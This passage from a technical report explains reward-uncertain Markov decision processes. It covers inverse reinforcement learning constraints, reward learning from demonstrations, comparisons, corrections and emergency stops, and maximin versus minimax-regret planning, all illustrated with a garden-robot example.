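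The best policy can even involve irrational probabilities. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and whole-number constraints, the best memoryless policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a rational one, so this policy cannot be the only solution to such a program.

The usual remedy is to assume that the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the possible transitions out of one state don't depend on those out of another. The intervals of a bounded-parameter MDP have this property, which is why Givan and colleagues could solve it efficiently. This assumption isn't needed when the uncertainty is in the rewards. For example, the inequality ℓ + o ≥ 10 links the rewards of two states, and it can easily be included in the linear program.

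If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, Grand-Clément's results require rectangularity for the rewards as well, which excludes constraints like the one on the lawn and the orchard. If the reward also depends on the next state, computing an action's expected reward involves multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Evaluating even a single policy then becomes NP-hard, although the set is a rectangular polytope. According to Grand-Clément, most papers that treat both kinds of uncertainty avoid this by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

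## Observed behaviour as linear constraints on reward: from 2000

A person who can't assign the lawn a numerical reward may still walk to it every day, and that habit restricts the possible rewards just as a statement would. Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the exact restriction in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a complete policy, and that this policy is optimal for some unknown reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding the rewards that explain the policy, the reverse of ordinary planning, which finds a policy for a given reward.

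Lecture slides from McGill (2024) trace the idea to Kalman, who posed a similar problem for control systems in 1964, and mention bee foraging and birdsong as behaviour that researchers might explain this way. Ng and Russell also considered apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill by watching an expert.

### From an optimal policy to inequalities

Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and write them as a column vector r. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state when the user follows policy π, and let P_a be the same matrix for taking action a in every state. The derivation has four steps.

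1. The value of following π from each state satisfies V = r + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its row for s lists the expected discounted visits to every state from a start in s.
2. If the user takes action a once and then returns to π, the value is r + γP_aV.
3. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no such deviation is better, so r + γP_πV ≥ r + γP_aV for every action a. Single deviations are enough to check, because applying the inequality again at each later step extends it to any number of deviations.
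4. The reward r of the current state is the same on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ (which must be positive) and inserting the formula for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything to the left of r is known, so each row is a linear inequality on the rewards. The value of an optimal policy is generally not linear in r, because the optimal policy changes with the reward. Here the observer already knows the optimal policy, so the constraints involve no maximisation.

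With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities. An observer could also compare π with every other deterministic policy, but with 64 states and four actions that would take more than 10³⁸ comparisons instead of 192 inequalities. If rewards also depend on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, but the condition stays linear. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* contains the derivation for that case, with the rewards already confined to a polytope.

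The complete policy matters because advice about one action in one state leaves the rest of the policy unspecified, and the rewards that fit such advice need not form a convex set.

In the garden, suppose the user always goes from the shed to the lawn. Going to the lawn instead of the yard replaces two discounted visits to the yard, counted from the moment of arrival, with two to the lawn. The inequality for the shed is therefore

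2ℓ − 2r(yard) ≥ 0.

The yard is worth 4, so ℓ ≥ 4, and the interval for the lawn shrinks from [0, 10] to [4, 10]. The shed's own reward has coefficient 0, because the user starts there whatever happens next.

This settles the choice between the yard and the lawn, but the lawn's reward remains uncertain. If the user later adds a pond worth 6, the robot can't tell from the old behaviour whether the lawn or the pond is better.

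### Why behaviour does not identify the reward

The number 4 in the garden example came from the yard's known reward. The behaviour showed only that the lawn is worth at least as much as the yard. In general, behaviour alone gives only such comparisons, because every inequality has 0 on its right-hand side. If r satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of r, and the sum of two solutions is also a solution. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at the origin.

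The cone always contains the zero reward and every other constant reward, because all policies earn the same under a constant reward and are therefore all optimal. Ng and Russell call this abundance of solutions degeneracy. It would prevent a maximin planner from distinguishing between policies, because a constant reward can be arbitrarily negative and still fit any behaviour, so no policy can guarantee a minimum value.

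For rewards that depend on the state and the action, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate a formula that produces every solution:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) − c(s, a),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. One may choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty c(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action the policy avoids. The penalty for the action it takes is 0. The chosen numbers turn out to be the optimal values, and the penalties are what a single wrong action costs. A deterministic policy leaves one free value per state and one free penalty per avoided action, which together are as many free numbers as there are rewards. Behaviour thus rules out many reward functions without fixing a single entry.

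Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so watching for longer doesn't help. For agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, they find that seeing the same reward pursued under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

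When rewards depend only on the state, some behaviour is consistent only with uninformative rewards. Suppose a user always walks from the yard to the lawn and from the lawn back to the yard, although staying is possible in both. The first habit implies that the lawn's value is at least as high as the yard's, and the second implies the reverse. The two states must therefore have equal values and equal rewards, so the user is indifferent between them.

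Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish problems in which some reward makes the policy strictly better than every deviation from those in which no reward does. They also describe a case in which no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, but this can't happen in an MDP, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

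The distinction matters when the observer must estimate the transition probabilities, because small errors change the coefficients of the inequalities and can break a tie either way. In the strict case, Komanduru and Honorio pick the reward with the smallest total size for which every inequality holds with a margin of 1. Let β be the largest margin that any reward of total size 1 can achieve under the true transitions. If no estimated coefficient is off by more than β/2, the reward they pick also makes the observed policy optimal under the true transitions. The number of samples needed for this accuracy grows roughly as n²·log(nk)/β².

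### Bounds turn the cone into a polytope

Ng and Russell also limit the size of every reward, requiring −R_max ≤ r(s) ≤ R_max. These limits form an interval set, which sets the scale of the rewards. Together with the inequalities from the behaviour, which link the rewards of different states, they define a polytope Ar ≤ b. The 2000 paper therefore already contains the kind of candidate set that an IRMDP uses.

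Ng and Russell then select one reward from the polytope. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they want the observed action to beat the next best one by as large a margin as possible, and they want the rewards to be small, ideally zero in most states. Their linear program maximises the sum of the margins minus λ times the total size of the rewards, with λ chosen by the designer.

In the garden example, this means maximising 2(ℓ − 4) − λℓ over the interval [4, 10]. If λ is below 2, the answer is ℓ = 10. If λ is above 2, it is ℓ = 4, which makes the yard and the lawn equally good, so a robot that planned with this reward might go to the yard. Nothing the user did favours either value of ℓ. A planner that keeps the whole interval avoids this arbitrary choice.

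### Comparing two trajectories

Observers rarely see a complete policy. The third algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* needs only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states visited and the actions taken. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The algorithm keeps a list of policies, finds weights that maximize the expert's advantage over the listed policies, plans with those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. McMahan and colleagues later built their list of policies in much the same way.

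The expert's lead over another policy is linear in the weights, and the same holds for any two trajectories. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted total of the features along a trajectory ξ, so that ξ has value w·Φ(ξ). If a user prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, then

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

Both totals are known, so the weights that fit the preference fill a half-space, as in the traveller's choice between two trips.

Suppose a mowing robot has two features, one for each step spent mowing grass (weight w₁) and one for each step spent driving over flowers (weight w₂). The short route crosses the flower bed at step 0 and mows at steps 1 and 2. The long route follows a path for two steps and mows only at step 2. With γ = 0.5:

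| Route | Discounted mowing | Discounted flower damage |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Long | 0.25 | 0 |

If the user prefers the long route, then −0.5w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, or w₂ ≤ −0.5w₁. For example, if a step of mowing has a reward of 1, a step on the flowers must have a reward of −0.5 or less.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, express four kinds of feedback as inequalities of this form:

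| Feedback | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The one the user performs | Every alternative from the same start |
| Comparison | The one the user picks | The other one, which may start elsewhere |
| Correction | The user's improved version | The robot's attempt from the same start |
| Emergency stop | The robot's path up to the stop, then standing still | The robot's path without the stop |

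In the general model, a user can sometimes choose the worse option. The inequalities are guaranteed to hold only in the limit where the user never does, so a mistaken demonstration could exclude the true weights.

Larian and colleagues measure how much uncertainty each kind of feedback leaves by computing the volume of the region of weights that satisfy all the inequalities. The region is a cone, so they limit it to weight vectors of length at most 1. In a small grid world with two features, this gives a wedge of a disc, whose area they estimate by testing a dense grid of points. They draw between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each kind and repeat every setting 100 times.

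Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. One demonstration reduced the disc to a narrow wedge, because it contrasts the best action in each visited state with all the alternatives, while each of the other kinds of feedback supplies one inequality per query. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but nearly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier. The inequality from an emergency stop involves only features that occur along one trajectory, so repeated stops tend to cut the region in similar directions.

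With unlimited feedback, the order reverses, and comparisons constrain the reward more than demonstrations do. Larian and colleagues prove that the region left by all possible comparisons is contained in the region left by all demonstrations, all corrections or all emergency stops. Every demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons, but a comparison can also rank two bad trajectories, which no demonstration does. The proof that the region is strictly smaller assumes that the other feedback leaves some correct ranking undetermined, which is close to assuming the result. In the experiment, comparisons never overtook demonstrations within 20 queries.

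### Ambiguity that only another environment removes

Even unlimited feedback may leave the weights ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. If every route in a garden crosses the flower bed once, at the same step, the flower damage cancels in every comparison between routes, so feedback from that garden cannot restrict w₂. In a garden with a way around the flowers, the robot would have no basis for choosing whether to avoid them.

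Larian and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a second environment has a difference between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then the true weights can be changed without affecting any comparison in the first environment, so the altered weights still fit all the feedback from it. If the change is large enough, it reverses a correct comparison in the second environment. In 200 random layouts of a 2 × 3 grid, the remaining region varied from a thin wedge to a large part of the disc.

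This led them to machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true weights looks for a small amount of feedback that conveys those weights. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), starts with all the distinct inequalities obtainable in the training environments. It repeatedly picks the environment that contributes the most uncovered inequalities, until all are covered. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within the chosen environments by the same rule.

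They tested HSCOT in two domains, a 6 × 6 grid world and LavaMiniGrid, where an agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. Each domain had 50 layouts with the same true weights, and 10 of the layouts played no part in the teaching. The lava weights were −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 per step. The baseline drew the same amount of feedback at random across the training layouts. In both cases, the learner then chose a single reward by a maximum-margin method. The table gives the average number of environments each method used over 10 runs:

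| Feedback | Grid world, HSCOT | Grid world, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT always used fewer environments than random teaching, though sometimes only slightly fewer, and the difference in performance was clearer. On the 10 unseen layouts, policies taught by HSCOT lost no value relative to the best policy in the grid world and almost none in the lava domain, while random teaching led to losses in every setting. In a separate evaluation over all 50 lava layouts, HSCOT's average loss was 0.188 with emergency stops and 0 with the other three kinds of feedback.

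Under random teaching, however, stops did better than comparisons in the lava domain. Stops occurred mostly when the agent was about to enter lava, the largest term in the reward, whereas two random trajectories seldom differ in their contact with lava. The value of a type of feedback therefore depends heavily on how the questions are chosen.

All the feedback was simulated and free of errors, and the teacher knew the true weights in advance. The experiment shows how much well-chosen inequalities can reveal about those weights. A planner that doesn't know them would have to find good questions on its own.

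### Planning with the average of the remaining rewards

When no more feedback is available, the planner still has to choose a policy for the rewards that remain. Lazzati and Metelli study this choice when an expert has acted in one environment and the planner must act in another, perhaps with a limit on some cost. They minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. They consider it too optimistic to pick one of these rewards arbitrarily, while minimising the worst loss can be too cautious and is hard to compute.

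Minimising the average loss over the candidate rewards is ordinary planning. Under a reward r, a policy with occupancy frequency f has loss (max over g of g·r) − f·r, where g ranges over the occupancy frequencies of all policies. The first term doesn't depend on f, so its average over the candidate rewards is a constant. The average of the second term is f·r̄, where r̄ is the average reward, or centroid of the set. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for r̄.

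In the garden example, the lawn's reward lies in [4, 10], which has centroid 7, and the pond is worth 6. The robot goes to the lawn under the average criterion but to the pond under maximin, because the lawn guarantees only 4.

An average over a cone doesn't exist, so one has to cut the cone off first, and the average then depends on where it is cut. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before the expert has done anything. For instance, suppose the lawn allows two activities and the yard only one, and the three rewards are independent. Each activity is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the lawn is the better destination with probability 2/3.

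They replace the box with a set that limits the optimal values and the value lost by a wrong action, instead of the rewards. The limits on the optimal values vary with the policy so that every deterministic policy is optimal on an equal share of the set. Giving policies equal shares is also a convention, and the shares may no longer be equal in the new environment.

With these limits, the centroid has a simple formula. In the expression for r(s, a) given earlier, the values V range symmetrically around 0, so their average is 0. The penalty for an avoided action ranges from 0 to some maximum C, so its average is C/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −C/2 for every other action. Adding C/2 and dividing by it changes no policy's rank and gives

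r̄(s, a) = 1 if the expert takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

In a state the expert never visits, each of the k actions is the best one for an equal share of the rewards, so each gets 1/k. Lazzati and Metelli also consider experts who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. For these experts, the observed probabilities determine the penalties exactly, and only the values V remain free. Under one such model, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action.

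These formulas don't use the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so the planner can compute the centroid from demonstrations alone. For a deterministic expert, the estimate is exact once every state on the expert's path has appeared in the data. If there are 20 such states and the rarest appears in a tenth of all trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough with 95% confidence, provided each trajectory has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

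The centroid is simple, but it rewards repeating the user's actions even where they no longer have the same effect. Suppose the user turned left at the shed to reach the lawn, but in a new garden left leads to the yard and right leads to the lawn. Every state has the same two actions, left and right, which make no difference once the robot has arrived. With γ = 0.5, turning left earns 1 at the shed and a discounted total of 0.5 in the unfamiliar yard. Turning right earns 0 at the shed and a discounted total of 1 on the lawn, if the robot goes on copying the user there. The robot therefore turns left and misses the lawn; it would turn right only if γ were above 2/3. The interval [4, 10] for the lawn's own reward leads to the correct choice in both gardens because it describes the place instead of the action, but it relies on the assumption that reward depends only on place.

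Lazzati and Metelli's simulations have a similar design. On a 10 × 10 grid, they reversed the effect of all four directions in the new environment and in some runs closed off certain cells. They compared the centroid policy with a policy chosen to match the expert's occupancy frequencies as closely as possible. The two behaved much alike and mostly replayed the expert's actions. The main difference was that the centroid policy gave equal importance to every state the expert visited, while the matching policy gave more to those the expert visited often. The simulations did not measure how much value either policy earned under a true reward. The method so far requires a separate table entry for every state and action.

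## Minimax regret over a reward polytope: 2009

Under maximin, the garden robot goes to the yard, worth 4, even if the lawn could be worth 1,000. Regan and Boutilier object in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that maximin generally leads to such conservative policies, because it optimizes only for the worst possible reward. They instead use minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best policy for the same reward. The statistician Leonard Savage had described the criterion in 1954 without endorsing it, and researchers had since applied it to single decisions.

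### Regret, maximum regret and minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier define the criterion in three stages. Let f be the occupancy frequency of the chosen policy, and let g range over the occupancy frequencies of all policies.

1. The regret of f under one reward r is the value it loses against the best policy for r: Regret(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f).
2. The maximum regret of f is its largest regret over the candidate set: MR(f) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r).
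3. The minimax regret of the set is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves: MMR(R) = min over f of MR(f).

Minimax regret can be pictured as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and an adversary who sees it then picks the candidate reward that maximizes the policy's regret.

Suppose f is the minimax regret policy and δ is its maximum regret. Then r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every candidate r, so no policy beats f by more than δ in expected value, whichever candidate is the true reward. No other policy has a smaller maximum regret. If δ is 0, f is optimal under every candidate, as going to the lawn is when the lawn is worth between 5 and 10.

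Regan and Boutilier argue for regret on the grounds that a policy should count as bad under some reward only if another policy does better under that reward. Suppose the robot's user might hardly care about the garden (the yard is worth 1 and the lawn 0), care a great deal (the yard is worth 4 and the lawn 10), or fall anywhere on the line between the two. Every policy has its lowest value with the user who hardly cares, so the maximin policy is the one that is best for that user, which sends the robot to the yard. Choosing the yard over the lawn gains at most 1, with that user, and forgoes 6 with the user who cares a great deal.

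If the robot goes to the lawn with probability x, it loses x with the first user and 6(1 − x) with the second. Minimax regret balances the two losses at x = 6/7, for a maximum regret of about 0.86. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point about uncertain transitions, where a low worst-case value may mean that the policy is poor or just that the situation is hard for every policy.

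### Hedging between the yard and the lawn

In the original garden, the yard is worth 4 and the lawn's reward ℓ is between 0 and 10. A robot that goes to the lawn with probability x has value 4(1 − x) + ℓx. The best policy for a known ℓ has value 4 or ℓ, whichever is larger. The regret is therefore

- (4 − ℓ)x if ℓ is at most 4, because the robot should have gone to the yard
- (ℓ − 4)(1 − x) if ℓ is at least 4, because it should have gone to the lawn.

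The first expression is largest at ℓ = 0, where it equals 4x, and the second at ℓ = 10, where it equals 6(1 − x). Always choosing the yard (x = 0) risks a loss of 6, and always choosing the lawn (x = 1) risks a loss of 4. Raising x increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving 4x = 6(1 − x) gives x = 0.6 and a maximum regret of 2.4.

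| Rule | Policy | Value if ℓ = 0 | Value if ℓ = 10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yard | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Plan for the midpoint, ℓ = 5 | Lawn | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | Lawn with probability 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

The mixed policy has smaller regret, but it guarantees a value of only 1.6, compared with 4 for the yard. If the midpoint is right, the mixed policy has value 4.6, a little less than the 5 the robot would get by going straight to the lawn.

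As with maximin, the guarantee applies to the expected value before the coin toss. If the lawn is worth 10, the robot loses nothing 60% of the time and 6 the other 40%. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) confirm in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* that the best policy under this criterion is generally randomised, and give a separate method for domains that allow only deterministic policies. In the garden, a robot that can't randomise should go to the lawn, for a maximum regret of 4.

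### Why the worst reward is hard to find

For fixed f and g, the difference r·g − r·f is linear in r. Regret is the maximum of these linear functions over all g, so it is convex in r. In the garden example, its graph against ℓ is a V that touches zero at ℓ = 4. A convex function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, which is why only ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 10 mattered.

If the polytope has few corners, the planner can list them as r₁, …, r_K, find the best value Vₖ for each by ordinary planning, and solve one linear program:

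minimise δ

subject to

- Vₖ − rₖ·f ≤ δ for every k
- the flow constraints on f, and f ≥ 0.

A reward set defined by an interval for each reward usually has far too many corners to list. The random test problems in the 2009 paper have 10 states and 5 actions, so each problem has 50 rewards and its reward set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

Maximin needs only a policy's lowest value, which is the minimum of a linear function, so one linear program can find it. Maximum regret is harder to compute because the adversary chooses r and g together, and the objective contains their product r·g. The resulting problem is quadratic and not convex, so a method that improves its solution step by step can stop at a local maximum.

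Regan and Boutilier explored a method that alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and finding the worst reward for the current pair of policies. Each step is a linear program. Suppose the robot always goes to the lawn and the search starts from ℓ = 5. The best policy for ℓ = 5 is also to go to the lawn, so the two policies have the same value under every reward. The search stops and returns a maximum regret of 0, although the true maximum is 4.

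### The master program and the subproblem

Regan and Boutilier's exact method generates corners only as needed, using Benders' decomposition, which McMahan and colleagues used in their maximin algorithm. The method alternates between two optimisations.

The master program is the linear program above with a short list of rewards in place of all the corners. Its solution is a policy f and a number δ. The adversary can choose only from this list, not from all of R, so δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.

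The subproblem computes the maximum regret of that f over all of R. The minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret any policy can have, so this gives an upper bound on it. If the bound equals the master program's value, f is the minimax regret policy. Otherwise, the reward found by the subproblem gives a constraint that the master program is missing and its current solution violates. The planner adds this constraint and solves the master program again.

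In the garden, starting with an empty list and the robot in the yard, the loop takes three rounds:

| Round | Probability of the lawn | Lower bound | Worst reward found | Upper bound | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ℓ = 10 | 6 | 6(1 − x) ≤ δ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ℓ = 0 | 4 | 4x ≤ δ |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | either | 2.4 | none |

To handle the product r·g, Regan and Boutilier describe the adversary's policy by its values instead of its occupancy frequencies. Let V(s) be the value of starting in state s and acting optimally under r, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Then r·g equals β·V, the average of V over the starting states. In this report's notation, the subproblem is

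maximise β·V − r·f

subject to

- Ar ≤ b
- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)
- Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a)·(1 − I(s, a))
- Σₐ I(s, a) = 1 for every state, with each I(s, a) equal to 0 or 1.

Each variable I(s, a) is either 0 or 1, and exactly one of them is 1 in each state. For that action, the third line becomes V(s) = Q(s, a). For the other actions, the large constant M(s, a) makes the upper limit on V(s) too high to matter. So V(s) is at least the value of every action and equal to the value of one of them, which makes V optimal under r. All the constraints are linear except the requirement that I(s, a) be 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer program, for which commercial solvers exist.

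The constant M(s, a) must be at least as large as any gap between V(s) and Q(s, a), but a needlessly large one makes the program harder to solve. Regan and Boutilier set M(s, a) to the highest value of the state when every reward is at its individual maximum, minus the lowest value of the action when every reward is at its individual minimum. These two reward functions need not belong to R.

The subproblem doesn't compute g, but the master program doesn't need it. The new constraint, β·V − r·f ≤ δ, takes only the reward and the optimal value from the subproblem.

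On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the loop needed relatively few constraints, and the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds, so stopping early is a good way to get an approximate answer. The master program is about as easy as an ordinary MDP. Nearly all the time goes into the subproblem, which has one switch per state-action pair. As the number of states grew, the computation time rose faster than in proportion, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs. (Their later work speeds up the subproblem with a list of nondominated policies.)

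### Letting the switches take fractional values

For larger problems, they let the switches take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. The subproblem then becomes an ordinary linear program, called the linear relaxation. It is much faster to solve, but V may no longer be the value of any policy.

The garden shows what can go wrong. At the shed, M is 10 − 4 = 6 for going to the yard and 10 − 0 = 10 for going to the lawn. If i is the switch for the lawn and 1 − i the switch for the yard, the upper limits on the shed's value are

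V ≤ 4 + 6i and V ≤ ℓ + 10(1 − i).

For the policy with x = 0.6, the relaxation's solution is ℓ = 0 and i = 0.375, where both limits equal 6.25, even though no area is worth more than 4 under this reward. The policy has value 1.6, so the computed regret is 4.65 instead of 2.4.

Regan and Boutilier therefore discard V, keep only the reward, which is still a valid candidate, and find its true optimal value by ordinary planning. For ℓ = 0 that value is 4, so the regret is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, which is correct.

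The relaxation may pick a reward that isn't the worst one, which makes the corrected figure too low. Over 100 runs on random MDPs, the error was small on average and didn't grow with the number of states. When the planner used the relaxation inside the loop, the relative error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. In a test with 90 states and 10 actions, each minimax regret computation took less than 3 seconds.

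An average error of a few percent is fine for comparing policies, but it weakens the guarantee. The loop may stop before it finds a reward under which the policy does badly, or it may fail to converge. In either case, the master program's δ is only a lower bound on the minimax regret. Someone who needs a firm limit on the loss can solve the exact subproblem once for the finished policy.

### Why planning one step at a time fails

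Ordinary MDPs have fast dynamic programming algorithms, which work through the decision stage by stage. Researchers have adapted dynamic programming to maximin, but Regan and Boutilier doubt that it can work for regret, because it would let the adversary set the rewards separately at each stage.

If we add a path from the lawn to the yard, the robot can spend its first step outside the shed on the lawn and all later steps in the yard. With γ = 0.5, each area gets half of the discounted visits, so this policy's value is 0.5ℓ + 2. The policy loses 3 if ℓ = 10 and 2 if ℓ = 0, so its maximum regret is 3. An adversary who could change ℓ between steps would set it to 0 while the robot is on the lawn, for a loss of 2, and to 10 once the robot is in the yard, for a loss of 3. The total is 5, which no single reward function can produce.

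This changes which policy looks best. Staying on the lawn forever has a maximum regret of 4 against either adversary. A planner that works stage by stage would therefore choose it over the policy that visits both areas, even though that policy's true maximum regret is lower.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless proposed a stage-by-stage method for uncertain costs and transitions. They start from a recursion that is correct for any one known model. In terms of discounted rewards, the loss of taking action a in state s is

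gap(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′),

where V is the optimal value. The regret of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these gaps along its path. They then let the adversary choose the worst model separately for each state and action. Their paper stated that this gives the exact minimax regret when the uncertainties are independent, as they are in an interval set.

That statement was wrong, and the garden is a counterexample. The gap for going to the yard is largest at ℓ = 10, where it is 6, and the gap for going to the lawn is largest at ℓ = 0, where it is 4. The recursion gives the mixed policy a regret of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, twice the true figure, and makes going to the lawn look best, with a regret of 4. Independence doesn't help because the gap for going to the yard includes the shed's optimal value, which depends on the lawn's reward, so the adversary can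 use one value of ℓ for one action and a different value for the other.

Rigter and colleagues attached a correction to the paper in February 2023. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) therefore presents the method as an approximation. The method can still be useful because an adversary with too much freedom makes the computed regret too high rather than too low.

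Rigter and colleagues also restrict the adversary to one change every n steps, which brings the calculated regret closer to its true value. In 250 simulated treatment problems with uncertain transitions, raising n from 1 to 3 reduced the average maximum regret from 0.596 to 0.497, on a scale where 1 is the worst result of any method on the same problem. It also increased the average computation time from 5 to 78 seconds.

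### Computing minimax regret is NP-hard

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

The proof doesn't show that exponential time is necessary. Even if P and NP differ, the hardest cases might take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so it tells us little about typical cases, and Xu and Mannor give algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. A candidate set with few corners is one easy case, since the linear program over all corners is then small.

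The hard part is the subproblem of computing a given policy's maximum regret. By a standard result, a linear program with very many constraints can be solved in polynomial time if a violated constraint can always be found in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for maximum regret would therefore also give one for finding the minimax regret policy.

The early algorithms handled only uncertain rewards. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extended minimax regret to uncertain transitions by sampling a finite set of possible models.

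Checking the corners is no longer enough when transitions are uncertain. Engelen and colleagues give an example in which an unknown probability p ranges from 0 to 1 and the difference in value between two policies is p(1 − p)/(4 − p). The difference is 0 at both ends of the interval and largest at p = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54. They prove that minimising the maximum regret over uncertain transitions is NP-hard even when the uncertainties are independent, an assumption that makes maximin planning efficient.

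*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies finite lists of MDPs and allows only deterministic policies. This problem is also NP-hard. However, if the MDPs differ only in their rewards and the planner may randomise, the linear program given earlier solves the problem efficiently, with one constraint per reward function.

Lutz and colleagues also consider preparing several policies and choosing among them once the true model is known. In all their tests, adding a second policy reduced the maximum regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. In the garden, two prepared policies remove the regret completely if the user says which area is better before the robot sets out.

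### Adding an option can change the choice

Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third option that the planner doesn't choose. Suppose the garden gets a terrace whose reward falls steadily from 6.5 to 0 as the lawn's rises from 0 to 10. The candidate set is still a line segment, so it is enough to check its ends:

| Choice | Regret if ℓ = 0 | Regret if ℓ = 10 | Maximum regret | Maximum without the terrace |
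|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lawn | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Terrace | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |

If the robot has to pick one area, adding the terrace switches its choice from the lawn to the yard, even though the values of the lawn and the yard haven't changed. If it can randomise, the probability of the lawn falls from 0.6 to 0.35. It never goes to the terrace in either case. Many decision theorists regard this influence as a defect, since the terrace seems irrelevant to whether the yard is better than the lawn. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because a new option leaves the lowest values of the old ones unchanged.

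A defender of minimax regret can reply that the terrace is relevant because it changes what the user could have had if the lawn turns out to be worthless, and regret measures the loss against what was possible. Moreover, a new policy can change the regret of the others only if it is strictly better than all of them under some candidate reward. In an IRMDP, the states, actions and transitions determine the set of policies, so nobody can manipulate the result just by listing more of them. The chosen policy can still change when a designer gives the robot a new action, even one it will never use.

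### Comparing losses across candidates

Minimax regret compares a loss under one reward function with a loss under another, which makes sense only if the two functions use the same unit. Multiplying all the rewards of one candidate by 10 doesn't change any preference it represents. But if we do this to the candidate with ℓ = 10, the yard is worth 40 and the lawn 100. The possible loss from going to the yard rises from 6 to 60, and the robot should go to the lawn with probability 0.94 instead of 0.6.

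The original garden avoids the problem because the yard is worth 4 under every candidate, which fixes the unit. Candidate sets that come only from observed behaviour or from comparisons between trips don't fix a unit, so the designer has to choose one, for example by setting the value of one well-understood outcome.

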